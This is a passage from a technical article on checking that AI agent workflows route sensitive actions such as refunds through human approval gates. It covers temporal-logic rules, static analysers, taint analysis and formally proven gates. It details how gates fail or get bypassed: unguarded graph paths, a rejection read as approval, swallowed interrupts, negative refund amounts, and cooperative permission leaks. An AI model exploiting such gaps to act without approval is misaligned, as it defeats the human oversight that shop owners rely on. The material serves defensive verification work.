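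A rule can look correct and still allow steps in the wrong order. For example, *Agentproof* includes a sample policy labeled "Deploy approval" that reads "tool:deploy -> F tool:approve", where F means "eventually". A run that deploys software first and gets approval later satisfies this policy.

This is a response rule, which requires one event to follow another. In linear temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, the usual form is

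G(deploy ⇒ F approve)

where G means "at every step". A review gate needs a precedence rule, which requires one event to come before another:

¬deploy W approve

The formula p W q means that p holds at every step until q occurs, and q may never occur. Here it forbids any deployment before the first approval. It still lets one approval cover every later deployment, so a stricter rule renews the requirement after each one:

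(¬deploy W approve) ∧ G(deploy ⇒ X(¬deploy W approve))

X means "from the next step". This is the same rule as the three-state automaton for the shop, with "deploy" in place of "pay".

Agentproof gives its arrow a meaning that differs from the usual response rule. Once deploy occurs, approve must follow before deploy occurs again. The change has a practical reason, since a monitor of a running agent could never declare the usual rule broken while an approval might still arrive. But it also means that a single deployment that nobody ever approves passes. The four rules give these verdicts on finished traces:

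| Trace | Usual response rule | Agentproof's arrow | Precedence | Precedence, renewed each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deploy | rejects | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| deploy, approve | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| approve, deploy | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| approve, deploy, deploy | rejects | rejects | accepts | rejects |

The usual response rule even rejects the correct order, because no approval follows the deployment.

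Agentproof's policy language has seven forms: a ban on an event, the arrow, "until", a response within k steps, a chain of responses, and rules combined with AND or OR. Developers can't write the precedence rule in it directly, because the rule needs "not deploy" and "until" takes only plain events. A response within k steps would catch a deployment that is never approved, but only after the deployment has happened.

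The arrow is close to what is needed, though. Its automaton has an idle state, a waiting state that it enters on deploy and leaves on approve, and a violation state that it enters if deploy occurs while it is waiting. Every deployment after the first therefore needs a new approval. If the automaton started in the waiting state, the first would need one too, which is the strict precedence rule. The language doesn't let an auditor choose the starting state, but the auditor can get the same result by temporarily adding a dummy node that emits deploy directly after the start, for this check only.

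### What Agentproof found

Agentproof converts workflows from four frameworks into one kind of graph. In LangGraph, the developer declares the nodes and edges. In the others, the tool has to infer some edges from the list of tasks in CrewAI, the speaking order of a group chat in AutoGen, or the nested agents in Google's Agent Development Kit. Xavier and colleagues grant that the graph algorithms are standard and that a short script could run any one of them. The conversion saves more effort, because they estimate that a general-purpose model checker would need about 60 lines of hand-written description for an eight-node email workflow.

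The tool runs six structural checks, which detect exits that no run can reach, nodes with no path to an exit, dead ends, routers with unconditional edges, graphs with no human node, and tool nodes that declare no tools. Xavier and colleagues tested the checks on 18 workflows they had written, with 5 to 12 nodes each. Five workflows had structural defects: two had dead ends, one could never finish, one had a wrongly built router, and one had a tool node without tools. Ten of the 18 had no human gate.

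That count of ten comes from checking only whether a workflow contains a human node, which is a much weaker test than the path check. The refund graph passes because it contains human_review, even though store credit bypasses that node. A workflow without a human node fails even if it only reads documents and has nothing to approve. The number of workflows with an unguarded path could therefore be higher or lower than ten. *Agentproof* describes the path check as an optional variant and reports no results for it on the 18 workflows.

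The count of ten missing gates is itself uncertain. The researchers sorted the findings into true positives, false positives and arguable cases, and excluded the arguable ones when calculating precision. They report a precision of 0.75 with one false positive, which implies that three of the ten findings were true positives and six were arguable.

A developer who follows the tool's published example may run only the weaker check. The quick start on the *Agentproof* page of PyPI, the public repository of Python packages, verifies a five-node workflow with the option require_human, which the researchers also set for their count. The two checks would agree on this example because review comes before the database write on the only path, but they may disagree on a workflow with branches.

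The 18 workflows also don't show how common the defects are in production. Xavier and colleagues included known mistakes on purpose, and they state that the percentages measure only what the tool can detect.

Checking a graph is fast. On artificial graphs, the structural checks took 0.04 milliseconds for 50 nodes and about 105 milliseconds for 5,000 nodes and 10,713 edges. At the larger sizes, the time grew faster than the graph because two of the checks scan the edges inefficiently. These timings don't include the product, which would have at most 15,000 node-state pairs for a three-state rule on 5,000 nodes.

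Most real programs are much smaller than the largest of these test graphs. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) extracted graphs from 5,399 agent programs on GitHub. The median graph had 208 nodes, and 95% had 721 or fewer. The largest had 3,370 nodes and 17,678 edges, more edges than any of the timed graphs. The extracted graphs also contain prompts, models and memory, which a workflow graph leaves out. In 59 sampled projects, *AGENTFLOW* found 314 tools and other capabilities but only 60 control policies, a category that includes human approvals, guardrails and permission checks. Gates seem scarce, but the figures don't show how many are missing, because many capabilities are harmless and one policy can cover several.

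The product search was tested less thoroughly than the structural checks, on 15 policies that the researchers also wrote. They compared it with monitoring 180 random traces, ten per workflow. The search found every violation of a ban or an arrow rule that the monitors found. It also found one more, a missing review after an email draft, on a path that none of the random traces had taken. Finding violations on such paths is the main advantage of checking the graph, but a single extra violation is little evidence of how much the check adds.

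### Where the graph and the run differ

Both searches treat every edge as usable, so they can report a path that the code would never take. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. It will happen if the shop lets small refunds skip human_review after an automatic check of the running total, because deleting human_review leaves the path for small refunds open. The auditor can treat the automatic check as a gate too, but then somebody has to verify the code for that check.

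Missing information can add many more impossible paths to the graph. In LangGraph, a function can choose the next node at run time. According to LangChain's reference page *add_conditional_edges*, the drawn graph shows such a branch leading to every node unless the developer declares the possible destinations. In the refund workflow, a routing function without declared destinations would therefore appear to lead straight to issue_refund, bypassing the reviewer.

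A declared graph can be wrong in a more dangerous way, by omitting an edge that the agent can take. A LangGraph node can also choose its successor by returning a `Command` object, and LangChain's *Graph API overview* instructs developers to annotate such a node with its allowed destinations so that LangGraph can draw the edges. If a developer adds a destination to the code but forgets the annotation, the drawing will lack that edge, and a tool that reads the drawing will miss any unguarded path through it.

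The check also depends on recognising the gates. For LangGraph, Agentproof looks for the word "human" in a node's name. It would treat a node called manager_approval as an ordinary model step and report the paths it guards as unguarded. It would treat a node called humanize_reply, which makes the agent's text sound friendlier, as a gate. If that node came between draft_credit and issue_credit, the tool would delete it from the graph and wrongly pass the store credit route.

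Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that names are unreliable, and plan to look next for LangGraph's interrupt_before and interrupt_after settings, which pause a run at chosen nodes. But LangChain's *Interrupts* advises against using these settings for human review and describes them as debugging aids. It recommends the interrupt function instead, which can go anywhere in a node's code and can depend on a condition. The planned method could therefore miss real gates and count debugging breakpoints as gates. The most reliable option that Xavier and colleagues list is for developers to label the human nodes explicitly, which takes little work in a graph of ten nodes.

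A run may also follow several paths at once. LangChain explains that when a LangGraph node has several ordinary outgoing edges, all the destinations run in parallel. Suppose the node `approved` has edges to both `issue_refund` and `issue_credit`. Each path contains one approval and one payment, so the product search passes both, but the run makes two payments on one approval. The proof in *Agentproof* doesn't cover this case because it defines a trace as a single path. The deletion check still works, since a node runs only if some chain of edges from the start has activated it. To check rules that count approvals, the analysis would have to track sets of active nodes, and 10 nodes have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such sets.

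The graph can change while a run is paused. LangGraph resumes the run with its saved data on whatever version of the graph the developer has compiled since. Suppose the old version asks the customer a question, then gets a review, then pays, and the new version gets the review before asking the question. Both versions pass the deletion check. But a run that paused at the question under the old version has not been reviewed, and under the new version it goes straight to payment. Before releasing a new version, developers should therefore run the deletion check on it from every node where an old run is waiting, as well as from the start.

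Some frameworks also let an agent add members or change the permitted moves during a run. Xavier and colleagues note that their guarantees no longer hold unless the tool rechecks the changed graph. They suggest running the checks in the build pipeline, which covers every edit to the declared workflow but no changes made after the build.

### Visited but not approved

Suppose the shop tries to close the gap by removing the edge from router to draft_credit. To soften rejections, it also adds an edge from human_review to draft_credit, so customers whose refunds are rejected get store credit instead. Every path to issue_credit now goes through human_review, so the deletion check passes, even though the agent issues credit exactly when the reviewer rejects a refund. If the auditor instead deletes the approved node and keeps human_review, the search finds the path from the rejection to issue_credit.

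That repair fails if the code lets a run reach approved without a yes. In LangGraph, the interrupt function returns the reviewer's answer, and the developer has to write the code that acts on it. LangChain warns against giving one node both a fixed edge and a Command, because both take effect. If human_review uses Command to send rejections to notify, but an old fixed edge still leads to approved, each rejected refund is also paid. The drawing looks the same as that of a correct workflow.

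A workflow can treat a reviewer's rejection as approval. LangGraph passes on the reviewer's answer without validating it unless the developer specifies a format. An example by LangChain tests the answer with a plain "if", and Python treats any non-empty text as true, so a review screen that returned the word "reject" would approve the action. Specifying a format with a true-or-false field helps, but the code must test that field, because the object that contains it counts as true even when the field is false.

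A node that calls the interrupt function can still run without pausing. The function stops a run by raising an exception, which is how programs signal errors. If the developer has wrapped the call in code that catches all errors, the exception never reaches the framework and the run continues. Any code placed before the call runs before anyone has answered. When the run resumes, the node starts again from the top and repeats that code, so a payment placed there could go out twice.

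The pause can also be inside a tool. In another of LangChain's examples, an email tool pauses for approval each time the model calls it, and the graph contains only a model node and a tool node, which alternate. The deletion check would flag the email tool as unguarded because the graph has no human node to delete. That would be a false alarm, but the auditor must read the tool's code to confirm that the pause comes before the email is sent before dismissing it.

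## Recovering the paths from source code

Many agents have no declared graph. The model can call its tools in any order, so the paths exist only in the code of the tools and the harness. To recover the paths, an auditor has to find the operations with sensitive effects, trace how the model can trigger each one and with what values, and look for a check on each path.

### Tracing a payment back to the model

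Suppose the shop rebuilds its agent in this style. Part of the Python code looks like this:

```python
 1  @tool
 2  def issue_refund(order, amount):
 3      if amount > 100 and not approved(order, amount):
 4          return "Approval needed"
 5      return pay(order, amount)
 6
 7  @tool
 8  def close_complaint(order, goodwill):
 9      add_note(order, "closed")
10      return settle(order, goodwill)
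11
12  def settle(order, amount):
13      return pay(order, amount)
14
15  def pay(order, amount):
16      return provider.post("/payments", order, amount)
17
18  def test_connection():
19      return pay("TEST", 0.01)
```

The marker `@tool` registers the function below it as a tool for the model. The sensitive operation is on line 16, where `pay` sends a request to the payment provider.

The auditor starts with a call graph, in which each node is a function and an edge leads from f to g if the code of f can call g. A backward search from line 16 finds every function that can cause a payment:

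| Calls back from the request | Functions reached |
|---|---|
| 0 | pay |
| 1 | issue_refund, settle, test_connection |
| 2 | close_complaint |

No code in the fragment calls `issue_refund` or `close_complaint`. The harness calls them when the model's output names them, so an ordinary call graph has no edge into either, and an analyser could mistake them for unused code. The auditor has to add an edge from the model to each registered tool.

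Wang and colleagues built AGENTFLOW to recover such edges. It recognises 143 constructs in five frameworks, including tool registrations and handoffs between agents. It records each possible transfer of control as a triple (a, g, t), where a is an agent, t is a tool or another agent, and g is the policy that guards the transfer, or ⊥ if there is none. In their example, an email tool's declaration contains a setting that always requires approval. An analyser that looks only for "if" statements would miss this gate and raise a false alarm.

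AGENTFLOW's own search for risky tools follows edges through policies as well as around them, so it can return a tool that sits behind an approval. To find only unguarded paths, an auditor would delete the approval policies from the graph before searching, as with a declared workflow.

### Which values the model controls

Data-flow analysis, or taint analysis when it tracks untrusted values, shows what the model can influence. The analyser keeps a set T of tainted variables. When the model calls a tool, all the tool's parameters enter T. After an assignment x = e, the new set is

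T′ = T ∪ {x} if e uses a variable in T, and T′ = T \ {x} otherwise

Where two branches meet, the analyser takes the union of their sets. At a call, it carries the taint to the called function's parameters.

In `close_complaint`, T starts as {order, goodwill}. Line 10 passes both values to `settle` and line 13 passes them to `pay`, so the model controls the amount on line 16. `test_connection` passes only constants. An analyser that keeps one summary of `pay` for all its callers would still mark the test payment as tainted, because the other callers pass tainted amounts. Analysing each call separately avoids this false alarm but takes longer.

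Taint analysis can also make a path look safer than it is. If a developer inserts `goodwill = 20` before line 10, the taint on the amount disappears. The model still controls when the tool runs, and six calls would give one customer $120. To check a review gate, the auditor therefore needs the call graph to show whether the model can trigger a payment, and the taint analysis to show whether the model can set the amount.

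### Recognising a check

Line 3 tests the amount and the approval on the path from `issue_refund` to `pay`. The run reaches line 5 only if the amount is at most $100 or `approved` returns true. The path through `close_complaint` and `settle` is unguarded because it has no such test, so the model can use it to pay any amount.

As with a review node in a graph, an analyser has to examine both outcomes of the test, not just confirm that every path to a refund runs it. If a developer replaces the "return" on line 4 with a command that writes a log entry, the test still runs before every refund, but the refund goes out whatever the result.

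Somebody also has to read the code of `approved`, because its name, like the word "human" in a node's name, doesn't prove what the code does. The function might look up the order but ignore the amount. Even a correct check on the right values may not be enough. *From Approval to Execution* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives four pairs of cases with identical checks but opposite outcomes, depending on whether the program executed the action it had checked or a later reconstruction of it.

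### Operations with no visible guard

*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) applied these steps on a large scale with a tool called AgentSecGraph. The tool looks for operations such as running a command, writing a file or sending a message. It then works backwards through the code surrounding each operation to check whether a value from the model or another outside source may reach it, and records anything that looks like a protection.

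In 67 public repositories of agent code, AgentSecGraph found 23,866 candidate operations. It recovered a dependency on an outside value for 9,821 of them (41.15%) and possible evidence of a guard for 3,075 (12.88%). The whole run took 50.8 minutes on a laptop.

Cui's totals don't show how many operations had both. Even if every operation with guard evidence also had a dependency, 9,821 − 3,075 = 6,746 operations would have had a dependency and no visible guard. That is about 100 per repository, too many to treat each one as a flaw. The proportions also vary widely by type of operation:

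| Operation | Candidates | Dependency recovered | Possible guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting files | 583 | 40.31% | 51.29% |
| Sending messages or email | 164 | 42.68% | 19.51% |
| Writing files | 5,013 | 84.14% | 12.61% |
| Changing permissions | 206 | 42.23% | 7.28% |
| Accessing databases | 1,304 | 8.13% | 2.76% |
| Calling external tools | 5,344 | 11.28% | 1.37% |

These differences arise partly because the analyser examines mostly local code, so it can miss a guard in another function or in a framework setting. If it looked only at `pay` in the shop's code, it would find no guard on line 16, although refunds through `issue_refund` have one. The guard figures don't measure review gates, because AgentSecGraph counts allowlists, format checks, sandboxes and resource limits as possible guards, none of which requires anyone's approval.

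An operation that looks dangerous in the code may be harmless in context. Cui reproduced 22 security-sensitive behaviours from 13 repositories under controlled conditions. One was a confirmed vulnerability, and another was awaiting disclosure. The other 20 had protections or constraints on their use that ruled out a vulnerability under the tested conditions.

A panel of five models helped choose which candidates to inspect first, so the 22 cases are not a random sample and are not evidence that 20 in 22 operations are safe. The label "guarded" also covers more than review gates. For example, if only trusted staff can use a payment agent, its unapproved payments may not count as a vulnerability, but they still break the shop's rule.

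Even a confirmed absence of guards does not prove that there is a vulnerability. In another of Cui's tests, four of nine cases had no guard, and Cui claims no vulnerability in any of those four. One was a tool that starts an application. Whether such a tool needs approval depends on the owner's list of sensitive actions, which the code does not contain.

### Three analysers and their error rates

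Other analysers look for more specific faults, which makes their errors easier to count. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) looks for unsafe operations in tool code, exposed credentials and risky configuration files. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) works out from the code what each tool can access, then searches for chains of tools that leak secrets or run untrusted code. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IAL-Scan, which looks for loops that keep calling models or tools without an effective limit. Such a loop matters for review if it comes after a gate, because it could repeat an approved payment.

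| Analyser | Detects | Ground truth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit | Unsafe tool code, credentials, configurations | 42 flaws that experts marked in 22 samples | 40 found, 6 false alarms |
| ACaM | Tool capabilities and dangerous chains | Manual labels for 24 agents, 14 with planted leaks | F1 of 0.983 for capabilities, mean score of 0.980 for chains |
| IAL-Scan | Loops without an effective limit | Manual review of 74 reports from 6,549 repositories | 68 confirmed, 6 false alarms, 7 known misses |

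F1 combines precision, the share of reports that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases found. The three results can't be ranked because they measure different things. None of the analysers was built to find missing approvals, so their error rates don't apply to a list of unguarded paths.

Agent Audit's designers also built its benchmark, and many of the 42 flaws are exposed credentials or bad configurations, which need no path analysis. The tool doesn't track data from one function to another. Suppose line 16 of the shop's code ran a database query, an operation Agent Audit looks for. The tool could not connect the query to `close_complaint`, two calls away. It could still report the query inside `pay`, because it treats every function's parameters as tainted, but only below the level of a warning. Findings start with a confidence of 0.90 in tool functions and 0.55 in ordinary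 functions, and a warning requires 0.60.

Agent Audit also multiplies a finding's confidence score by 0.20 if the code contains certain protective calls, one of which only checks a value's type. The score for a finding in a tool would then fall from 0.90 to 0.18, and the analyser suppresses findings below 0.30. Checking that a refund amount is a number doesn't limit the amount, so a setting that reduces noise in a security scan could hide a missing gate.

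ACaM, by contrast, records calls that clean or check data but never treats the data as safer afterwards. This avoids relying on a useless check but causes more false alarms. ACaM also has no property for human approval, so an auditor could not use its standard output to tell the guarded refund from the unguarded goodwill payment.

Santra and colleagues planted the leaks in the 14 test agents themselves, but they had no ground truth for the 43 unmodified agents. For those, they checked the 123 most severe paths by hand and confirmed that all of them exist in the code. Only a separate verification agent checked the roughly 1,800 less severe paths. It accepted more than 98% of its candidates, which could mean that ACaM is accurate or that the verifier is lenient.

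IAL-Scan found 68 real cases and is known to have missed seven, so its recall is at most 91%. It may be lower, because Hou and colleagues looked for misses only in the 264 projects where the static stage had already found a candidate. The other 6,285 projects could contain more missed cases.

IAL-Scan also depends on a language model to remove false alarms. Its static stage produced the same 340 candidates each time, of which 272 were false alarms. In three runs, the model cut these candidates to 74, 73 and 70 reports, which contained 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed cases. A team that used this filter before each release could lose a real finding even if the code had not changed. For unguarded paths, it is safer to use the model to sort the candidates and keep the ones it rejects.

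Asking a model to read the whole project worked less well in both studies. A coding agent with GPT-5.5 found 50 of the 68 confirmed loops, although a three-minute limit per project held it back. In the tests of ACaM, models working alone usually named the source and destination of a leak correctly but failed to give the full chain of calls between them 40% of the time, compared with 7% for ACaM. An auditor needs that chain to check for a gate. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

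### Why no analyser can give an exact list

Better tools can reduce these errors but cannot remove them all. Consider two lines of code:

```python
run(p)
pay(order, 400)
```

The payment happens only if the program `p` finishes, so an analyser that could always tell whether an unapproved payment is possible could also tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others don't.

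Real computers have finite memory, so an analyser could in principle examine every state, but a single kilobyte has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, which is too many to examine in practice.

The theorem still allows a complete list if the auditor accepts false alarms. An analyser could report every call to `pay` that it finds, which would miss no path through those calls but would do little to identify which calls need repair. It could also solve an easier problem, such as checking a declared workflow. That check always finishes because it examines a finite graph and ignores what the code in each node computes.

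Agents that can change permissions raise a related problem. Suppose a support agent can create helper agents and pass tools to them, and the shop wants to know whether any helper could obtain the payment tool. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) studied this kind of question in *Protection in Operating Systems*, describing permissions as a matrix with a row for each user or program, a column for each object and a set of rights in each cell. A command tests whether certain cells contain certain rights. If they do, it adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys rows and columns.

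A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it into a cell that did not contain it before. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can decide, for every set of commands and every starting matrix, whether a given right can leak. Their proof encodes a Turing machine, a simple model of a general computer, in the matrix. Rights in the cells represent the symbols on the machine's tape, and commands carry out its moves. The right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, so an algorithm that could always decide whether a right can leak would also solve Turing's halting problem.

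The question becomes decidable if the commands are simple enough, for example if each makes only one elementary change. The take-grant model goes further and fixes the rules for everyone. It represents permissions as a graph whose edges carry rights, and two of these rights govern how the others spread:

- If x has the "take" right over y, x can acquire any right that y holds.
- If x has the "grant" right over y, x can give y any right that x holds.

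In the take-grant model, anyone can also create a new node with any rights over it, or give up rights. *A Linear Time Algorithm for Deciding Subject Security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) proved that whether a right can leak is decidable in time proportional to the size of the graph. If every node can act, node x can obtain a right over node z exactly when some node already holds that right and is connected to x by a chain of take or grant edges, whichever way the edges point.

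The direction doesn't matter because nodes can cooperate. Suppose a treasurer agent holds the right to pay from the shop's account, and a coordinator has only the grant right over the treasurer. The coordinator creates a helper, keeps take and grant rights over it, and gives the treasurer the grant right over it. The treasurer can then give the payment right to the helper, and the coordinator can take it from the helper. The model assumes the worst case, in which the treasurer cooperates.

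The take-grant analysis is fast, but its rules cannot represent that a transfer needs a person's approval. An auditor can use the model to find out which agents could ever hold the payment tool, but not whether they would go through a review gate when they use it.

### Code that analysers leave out

An analyser usually misses a path because its designers chose to ignore some features of the programming language, and rarely as a direct result of undecidability. *In Defense of Soundiness* (Livshits, Sridharan, Smaragdakis and colleagues, 2015) observes that virtually all published whole-program analyses handle most language features conservatively but knowingly leave out some difficult ones. The paper calls such analyses "soundy" and asks researchers to state which features they omit and how the omissions affect the results.

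Reflection, by which a program looks up its own parts by name while running, is a typical omission. A developer at the shop could replace several payment functions with one line:

```python
getattr(provider, action)(order, amount)
```

Here `getattr` finds the function whose name is in `action`. If the model chooses that name, the line can send a payment even though the word "post" never appears. To be sound, an analyser must assume that the line can call any function of `provider`, or any function at all if it doesn't know what `provider` is. This becomes unmanageable in large programs. Version 4.18.5 of the Linux kernel has about 247,000 functions and 115,000 indirect calls. Connecting every indirect call to every function would create about 28 billion edges, and almost every operation would seem reachable from everywhere.

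Agents often load their tools at run time. The harness may read the list of tools from a database, or load every plugin in a folder, including any installed after the audit. When tools run on a remote server, the agent's code may contain only the server's address, and the server's owner can change a tool without touching the agent. Source code also can't show everything a general-purpose shell tool will do, since the effects of a command depend on text that the model writes later.

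Analysers treat these gaps differently. ACaM marks code that it cannot resolve as "UNKNOWN", so the auditor can see where the analysis stopped. But when a program assembles a file's path at run time, ACaM treats the file as containing no secrets, which can hide a leak. IAL-Scan records an unresolved call without adding a definite edge, so a loop through that call can go unreported. Wang and colleagues describe AGENTFLOW as over-approximate, but this can hold only for the constructs it recognises. If a developer registers a tool in some other way, the tool may not appear in the graph.

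Agent Audit can connect to a running tool server, list its tools and examine their descriptions without calling the tools. It can also flag changes from a saved baseline, which would reveal a new tool or an altered description, but not a change in the server's code that leaves the description the same.

An auditor should therefore list unresolved calls alongside unguarded paths, and treat each one as a possible path to a payment until someone has read the code. The shop can also save a list of the tools the auditor examined and configure the harness not to start if the loaded tools differ. This check detects new plugins, but not remote tools that change while keeping the same name.

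### The Linux precedent

Operating-system researchers faced a similar task in 2002. The Linux Security Modules framework lets administrators choose their own access rules. Its developers had inserted hooks throughout the kernel by hand. Each hook calls a security module, which allows or denies a sensitive operation before it runs. A missing hook would leave an operation unguarded.

Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, treated this as a type-checking problem. A variable's type specifies what kind of value it holds, and CQUAL is a tool that adds extra labels to types in C. The researchers labelled objects "unchecked" until a hook had authorised them, and required "checked" objects wherever the kernel performs a controlled operation. CQUAL reported a type error if an unchecked object could reach such an operation through any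 chain of calls.

With some extra analysis based on the GCC compiler, the researchers could verify complete mediation for operations on key kernel data structures. They also found several potential vulnerabilities and showed that one was exploitable. The kernel's developers later adopted a fix.

Complete mediation shows only that some hook ran before the operation, but it could be the wrong one, such as a read check before a write. To rule this out, the researchers needed a separate list of the permissions each operation requires. Their main difficulty was false alarms.

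The analysis could also miss errors. C programmers can use a cast to make the compiler treat a value as another type, and Zhang (2002) explains that CQUAL would then infer the label it needed and report nothing. A script handled explicit casts by marking these values as unchecked. A similar problem, in which CQUAL wrongly inferred that part of a file-system object had been checked, remained in the results.

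The same team also built tools that monitor the hooks in a running kernel. Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002) explain in *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* that static analysis can cover all paths that respect the type system, which runtime analysis does not, but that it produces more false alarms.

The shop's developers could use the same method by defining a type called `ApprovedPayment`, letting only the approval check create values of that type, and making `pay` accept nothing else. With type annotations in place, a Python type checker would then reject line 13, where `settle` passes on an ordinary amount. As in Linux, a cast would silence the error, and Python doesn't stop other code from creating an `ApprovedPayment`. The auditor would still have to search for casts and for other code that creates the type, but that would be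 much quicker than tracing every path to a payment.

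## Proving the gate for any call the model proposes

Even if every path to a payment passes through a gate, the gate still has to make the right decision on every call. The model writes those calls, and nobody can predict them all. A proof can avoid this difficulty by assuming nothing about the model. It has to show that the gate never lets through a payment that breaks the rule, whatever call the model proposes, with any arguments, at any moment. The search of the refund graph treated the router the same way, following both edges regardless of which remedy the model would prefer.

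### An invariant for the refund gate

Suppose the shop puts one gate in front of issue_refund and issue_credit, and limits unapproved payments to a total of $100 per complaint. For each complaint, the gate keeps two records. The number t is the total it has let through without approval, and it starts at 0. The set H holds the unused approvals, each for one tool, order and amount, and it starts empty. Only the reviewer's screen can add to H. When the model proposes a payment of a dollars, the gate applies the first of these rules that fits:

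1. If a is not a positive number, deny the call.
2. If H contains an approval for exactly this payment, remove it from H and pay.
3. If t + a ≤ 100, replace t with t + a and pay.
4. Otherwise, deny the call.

Let u be the amount the customer has actually received without approval. The shop wants a proof that u ≤ 100 after every step of every run.

An invariant is a statement that is true in every state a system can reach. The usual way to prove one is induction. Write Init for the starting condition, I for the statement and s → s′ for a step from one state to the next. The proof needs two facts:

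Init(s) ⇒ I(s)

I(s) and s → s′ ⇒ I(s′)

A statement that meets both conditions is an inductive invariant. The obvious candidate, u ≤ 100, fails the condition about steps. In a state with u = 100 and t = 0, the candidate is true, but the gate would let another $60 through. The gate can never reach that state, but the candidate is too weak to exclude it. A stronger statement works:

u ≤ t ≤ 100

Both numbers are 0 at the start, and the following table covers every possible step.

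| Step | Change in t | Change in u | Why the statement stays true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment with a matching approval | none | none | The payment counts as approved |
| Payment within the limit, and the provider pays | + a | + a | The gate has checked that t + a ≤ 100 |
| Payment within the limit, and the provider fails | + a | none | u is now further below t |
| Any other proposed payment | none | none | The gate denies it |
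| The reviewer approves something | none | none | Only H changes |
| The model writes text or calls another tool | none | none | No money moves |

The statement is therefore true after any number of steps, and proving it for a long run takes no more work than for a short one. The earlier search of the graph and automaton also covered runs of any length, which was possible because the automaton had only three states. Here, t alone can take 10,001 values if the gate counts in cents.

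An attempted proof can also expose mistakes in the gate. Suppose the developers had left out rule 1 and the model proposed a refund of −$100. The provider would reject it, but the gate would already have lowered t to −100, and the model could then pay $200 without approval. A tester might never try a negative refund, but the induction would fail on this case because t falls while u does not.

In the last row of the table, "No money moves" is true of other tools only if the shop's inventory of effects is complete. If the agent also has create_voucher and can message customers, u can rise while t stays the same, and the proof no longer applies to the real agent.

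### Why the model's randomness does not matter

A model chooses its output partly at random, so the same complaint may lead to a refund on Monday and store credit on Tuesday. This randomness affects which of the possible traces occurs. The probability of a violation is the total probability of the traces that violate the rule, so if no possible trace violates it, that probability is zero, however likely each trace is. The proof therefore still holds if an attacker manipulates the model through a complaint, or if the shop switches to a different model. A test result carries over much less reliably, because it depends on the model and prompts the testers used.

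For the proof to cover any call the model proposes, the gate can't rely on anything the model merely asserts. If issue_refund had an argument called customer_confirmed, the worst-case model would always set it to true, so the proof couldn't use it. The evidence has to come from somewhere the model can't write to, such as the reviewer's screen or the shop's order database. The proof doesn't depend on the reviewer's judgement either. It holds even if the reviewer approves everything, so it offers no protection against wrong decisions.

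### A finite machine with an arbitrary chooser

If a system has a finite number of states, a program can explore them all, and nobody has to find an invariant. AgentVerify, a 2026 preprint by Dantas and colleagues, places the model inside a finite-state machine that has a branch for every choice the model could make at each decision. A model checker, a program that searches such machines, can look for a branch that violates a temporal formula. AgentVerify has formulas for memory, tool calls, agent skills and the points where a person must be involved.

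The number of states is the main obstacle. If up to 20 different payments could be awaiting use in H, then H would have 2²⁰ possible values, and combining these with the values of t gives about 10 billion states. Developers can shrink the machine by merging states, for instance by recording only whether a payment fits within the limit, but then they must make sure the smaller machine still includes everything the harness can do. Dantas and colleagues say existing verified systems handle 5 to 30 actions, and they found no study that applied model checking to realistic tasks with hundreds of actions.

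One survey rated AgentVerify at high risk of bias, along with 11 of the other studies it covered. Six studies received a low rating, 14 received a moderate one, and the remaining six made no empirical claim to rate. The high-risk studies are preprints and early-stage papers with thin evaluations in a single domain, effectiveness claims without numbers, or a language model as the judge with no ground truth. The rating is a reason to distrust AgentVerify's measured performance, but it doesn't affect the logic of assuming that the model may propose any call. Model checkers have long treated other unpredictable inputs the same way. The ratings are also somewhat uncertain, since no second reviewer repeated them.

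### LeanGuard's admission rule

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a working gate and proved that it applies its rules correctly. They wrote both the rules and the gate's decision procedure in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The model never sees any Lean and only proposes ordinary tool calls. For each call, a component called the adapter reads the current state of the application's database to collect the facts the rules need.

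A policy has three kinds of rule. A permit makes a call eligible, a requirement must be true whenever it applies, and a forbid blocks the call outright. Let c be the proposed call together with the facts and the history, and let 𝒫, ℛ and ℱ be the permits, requirements and forbids that apply to it. The gate allows the call exactly when

(some p in 𝒫 is true of c) ∧ (every r in ℛ is true of c) ∧ (no f in ℱ is true of c) ∧ (no rule produced an error)

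For the refund agent, one permit could cover both payment tools, and a requirement could state that each payment must either be within the limit or have a matching approval. The gate denies calls to any tool without a permit by default, so a tool that someone adds without updating the policy can't run through the gate.

The condition about errors prevents missing data from satisfying a requirement. Suppose a requirement reads "the customer is not on the fraud list" and the customer's record is missing. A poorly written program could treat the customer as not on the list and let the payment through. LeanGuard treats the missing record as an error and denies the call.

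Rules can also refer to the past. ONCE is true if an event has occurred before, and SINCE is true if a condition has held continuously from some earlier event until now. "ONCE approve" lets one approval cover every later payment, while "no payment SINCE approve" requires a new approval for each payment. LeanGuard also ties each confirmation to the exact call, its arguments and the state of the data, and lets the agent use it only once. It records a call as dispatched before the tool runs, so if a payment times out, the confirmation has already been used and a retry needs a new one.

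The main theorem covers every policy and every context. If the gate returns "allow", the context satisfies an independent mathematical definition of the admission rule, and the harness runs a tool call only after the gate has allowed it. Lean checks the proofs once, when the developers build the policy, so no call waits for a new proof. A script rejects any theorem that depends on "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

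This theorem shows that the gate correctly applies whatever policy it has. For some applications, Sankar and colleagues also proved a result closer to what an auditor wants. Under one particular policy, every call the gate allows has a valid grant for each of its effects and, if the call needs approval, an unused approval.

### What LeanGuard stopped, and at what cost

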